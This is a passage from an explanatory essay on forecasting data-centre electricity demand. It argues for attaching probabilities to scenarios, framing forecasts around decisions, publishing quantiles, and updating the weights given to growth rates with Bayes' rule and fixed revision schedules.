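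Fan and colleagues calculated emissions only for their middle pathway, so the example does not show how likely data centres are to need an even lower figure. They say they aim to prepare for the future rather than predict it, and they attach no probabilities to their pathways, so a reader cannot tell whether their range of 770 to 4,300 TWh for 2050 should contain the outcome half the time or nine times in ten.

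Morgan and Keith argued in 2008 that scenarios without probabilities can mislead. People tend to judge an event as likely if they can easily imagine it, and a detailed story is easy to imagine. Readers may then overlook other ways of reaching the same total, or totals that no scenario includes.

The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a background note for a workshop, points out that forecasters can assign a probability to a range of future values. Some defend leaving probabilities out because a scenario is a single line through time, and the chance that the future follows any exact line is zero. The note accepts this, but a forecaster can still estimate the chance that energy use in 2050 will fall between 2,000 and 3,000 TWh.

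Probabilities can also mislead, because people tend to be overconfident when they estimate them. In laboratory studies summarised in the same note, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value half the time, but usually contained it only 20–40% of the time. The true value should have fallen outside their widest ranges 2% of the time, but did so 5–50% of the time. The weights of 25%, 50% and 25% used above could be just as overconfident.

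Even if the forecaster gives the scenarios no weights, a utility that builds for the central one is acting as if the others were unlikely. If the forecaster states the weights, the utility can challenge them, and researchers can later check a series of such forecasts against what happened. For 2045, probabilities for broad ranges are therefore more useful than unweighted scenarios, provided the forecaster also shows the results for other reasonable weights.

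### Starting from the decision

Planners often do not need precise weights. Morgan suggests starting with the decision and asking whether a different forecast would change it. If it would, but nobody can forecast precisely enough, planners should look for a choice that works reasonably well in every case or one they can make in stages.

Suppose a utility will need a new transmission line if data centres' demand in its area at least doubles by 2035, and being without a needed line would cost three times as much as building one that stays unused. The utility should then build if the chance of needing the line is above 25%, where the expected costs are equal. If the three regimes apply to its area, demand at least doubles at both the middle and fast rates, so the chance is 75%. Even with weights of 40%, 50% and 10%, the chance is 60%, so the utility should still build.

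It is harder to decide whether to build a second line that the utility needs only if demand quadruples. Only the fast growth rate would quadruple demand, and its weight is exactly 25%. A small change in that weight would reverse the decision, so the utility would do better to secure the land and permits now and decide on construction later.

The area a forecast covers matters as much as the weights. Koomey (2026) reports in *MIT processor database just released*, a blog page with notes on recent talks, that only one of four major utility areas in Ohio has had significant demand growth in recent years. In many states demand has not grown at all. A utility in such a state should not apply world growth rates to its own area.

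### What to publish

Forecasters should publish the starting level and growth rates along with the totals. Readers can then replace a rate they doubt, and later researchers can tell whether an error came from the starting level or the growth rates. In *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, Koomey (2026) urges regulators to examine the assumptions behind forecasts of explosive growth and warns of a long-standing tendency to overestimate computing's energy use. Regulators should examine forecasts of slow growth just as closely, since the projections made during the plateau were too low.

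A forecast should also give quantiles, which are levels that consumption has a stated chance of staying below. The next table uses the original weights, yearly shocks of 5 percentage points and no ceiling.

| Chance that use in 2045 is lower | Independent decades, TWh | First rate continues, TWh |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 680 | 490 |
| 25% | 1,240 | 1,050 |
| 50% | 2,100 | 1,970 |
| 75% | 3,800 | 4,500 |
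| 95% | 8,100 | 11,800 |

With a ceiling of 10,000 TWh, the bottom row falls to about 4,600 and 5,500 TWh, while the top row hardly changes. If the first rate continues, few outcomes are near 4,500 TWh, because that level is in the gap between middle and fast growth. In that case, the forecaster should publish the three regimes as well as the quantiles.

A forecast's headline result needs to include the range. According to a note from the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, many users ignore written cautions and treat a single line as a prediction. Some forecasters give a single figure because they believe readers cannot handle uncertainty, but the Center says people routinely use rain probabilities and hurricane maps with a widening cone.

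### When to change the weights

Forecasters should decide in advance what evidence would change the weights. Koomey and Masanet name five influences on AI's future energy use: demand for AI services, the efficiency of computing, cooling and power equipment, limits on deployment, and government policy. A forecaster could track demand through the capacity of AI chips sold each quarter and the revenue AI companies earn from it. If the capacity sold grew much more slowly than the recent 2.5-fold a year, the forecaster would give more weight to the slower regimes, unless a lull between chip generations explained the slowdown.

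A shortage of chips or transformers shows that demand is strong, but it also gives companies a reason to save energy. Koomey and Masanet see the AI industry turning to efficiency as it runs into constraints, much as data centre operators did after 2005. A shortage could therefore be a sign of fast growth next year and slower growth five years later.

Actual consumption gives the clearest evidence. Suppose the log growth rate averages 0.12 over the next two years and yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.05. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, then changes the weights for the first decade as follows.

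| Growth rate | Weight before | Weight after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (0.01) | 25% | under 1% |
| Middle (0.07) | 50% | 51% |
| Fast (0.15) | 25% | 48% |

The mean for 2045 rises from 2,800 to about 3,700 TWh if the decades are independent, and from 3,570 to about 5,700 TWh if the first decade's rate continues. The same two years of data therefore change the forecast much more when the forecaster expects growth regimes to last. In practice the weights should move less, because estimates of past consumption are uncertain and researchers often revise them.

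Revising the forecast on a fixed schedule, such as once a year, makes it harder to put off an unwelcome change. At each revision, the forecaster should update the starting level separately from the growth rates and compare earlier forecasts with what happened. The consultancy E3 (2025) likewise recommends verified starting figures, varied scenarios and continuous feedback on performance. According to RMI's *Planners have tools to manage large load forecast uncertainty*, the national association of US utility regulators included checks of past forecasts in its 2026 guidance on large new loads.

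Utilities in the 1970s also revised their forecasts every year, but in steps too small to catch up with the slowdown. If they had given slower growth even a small weight in 1973 and updated that weight by a rule agreed in advance, their forecasts could have fallen much faster after several years of low growth.
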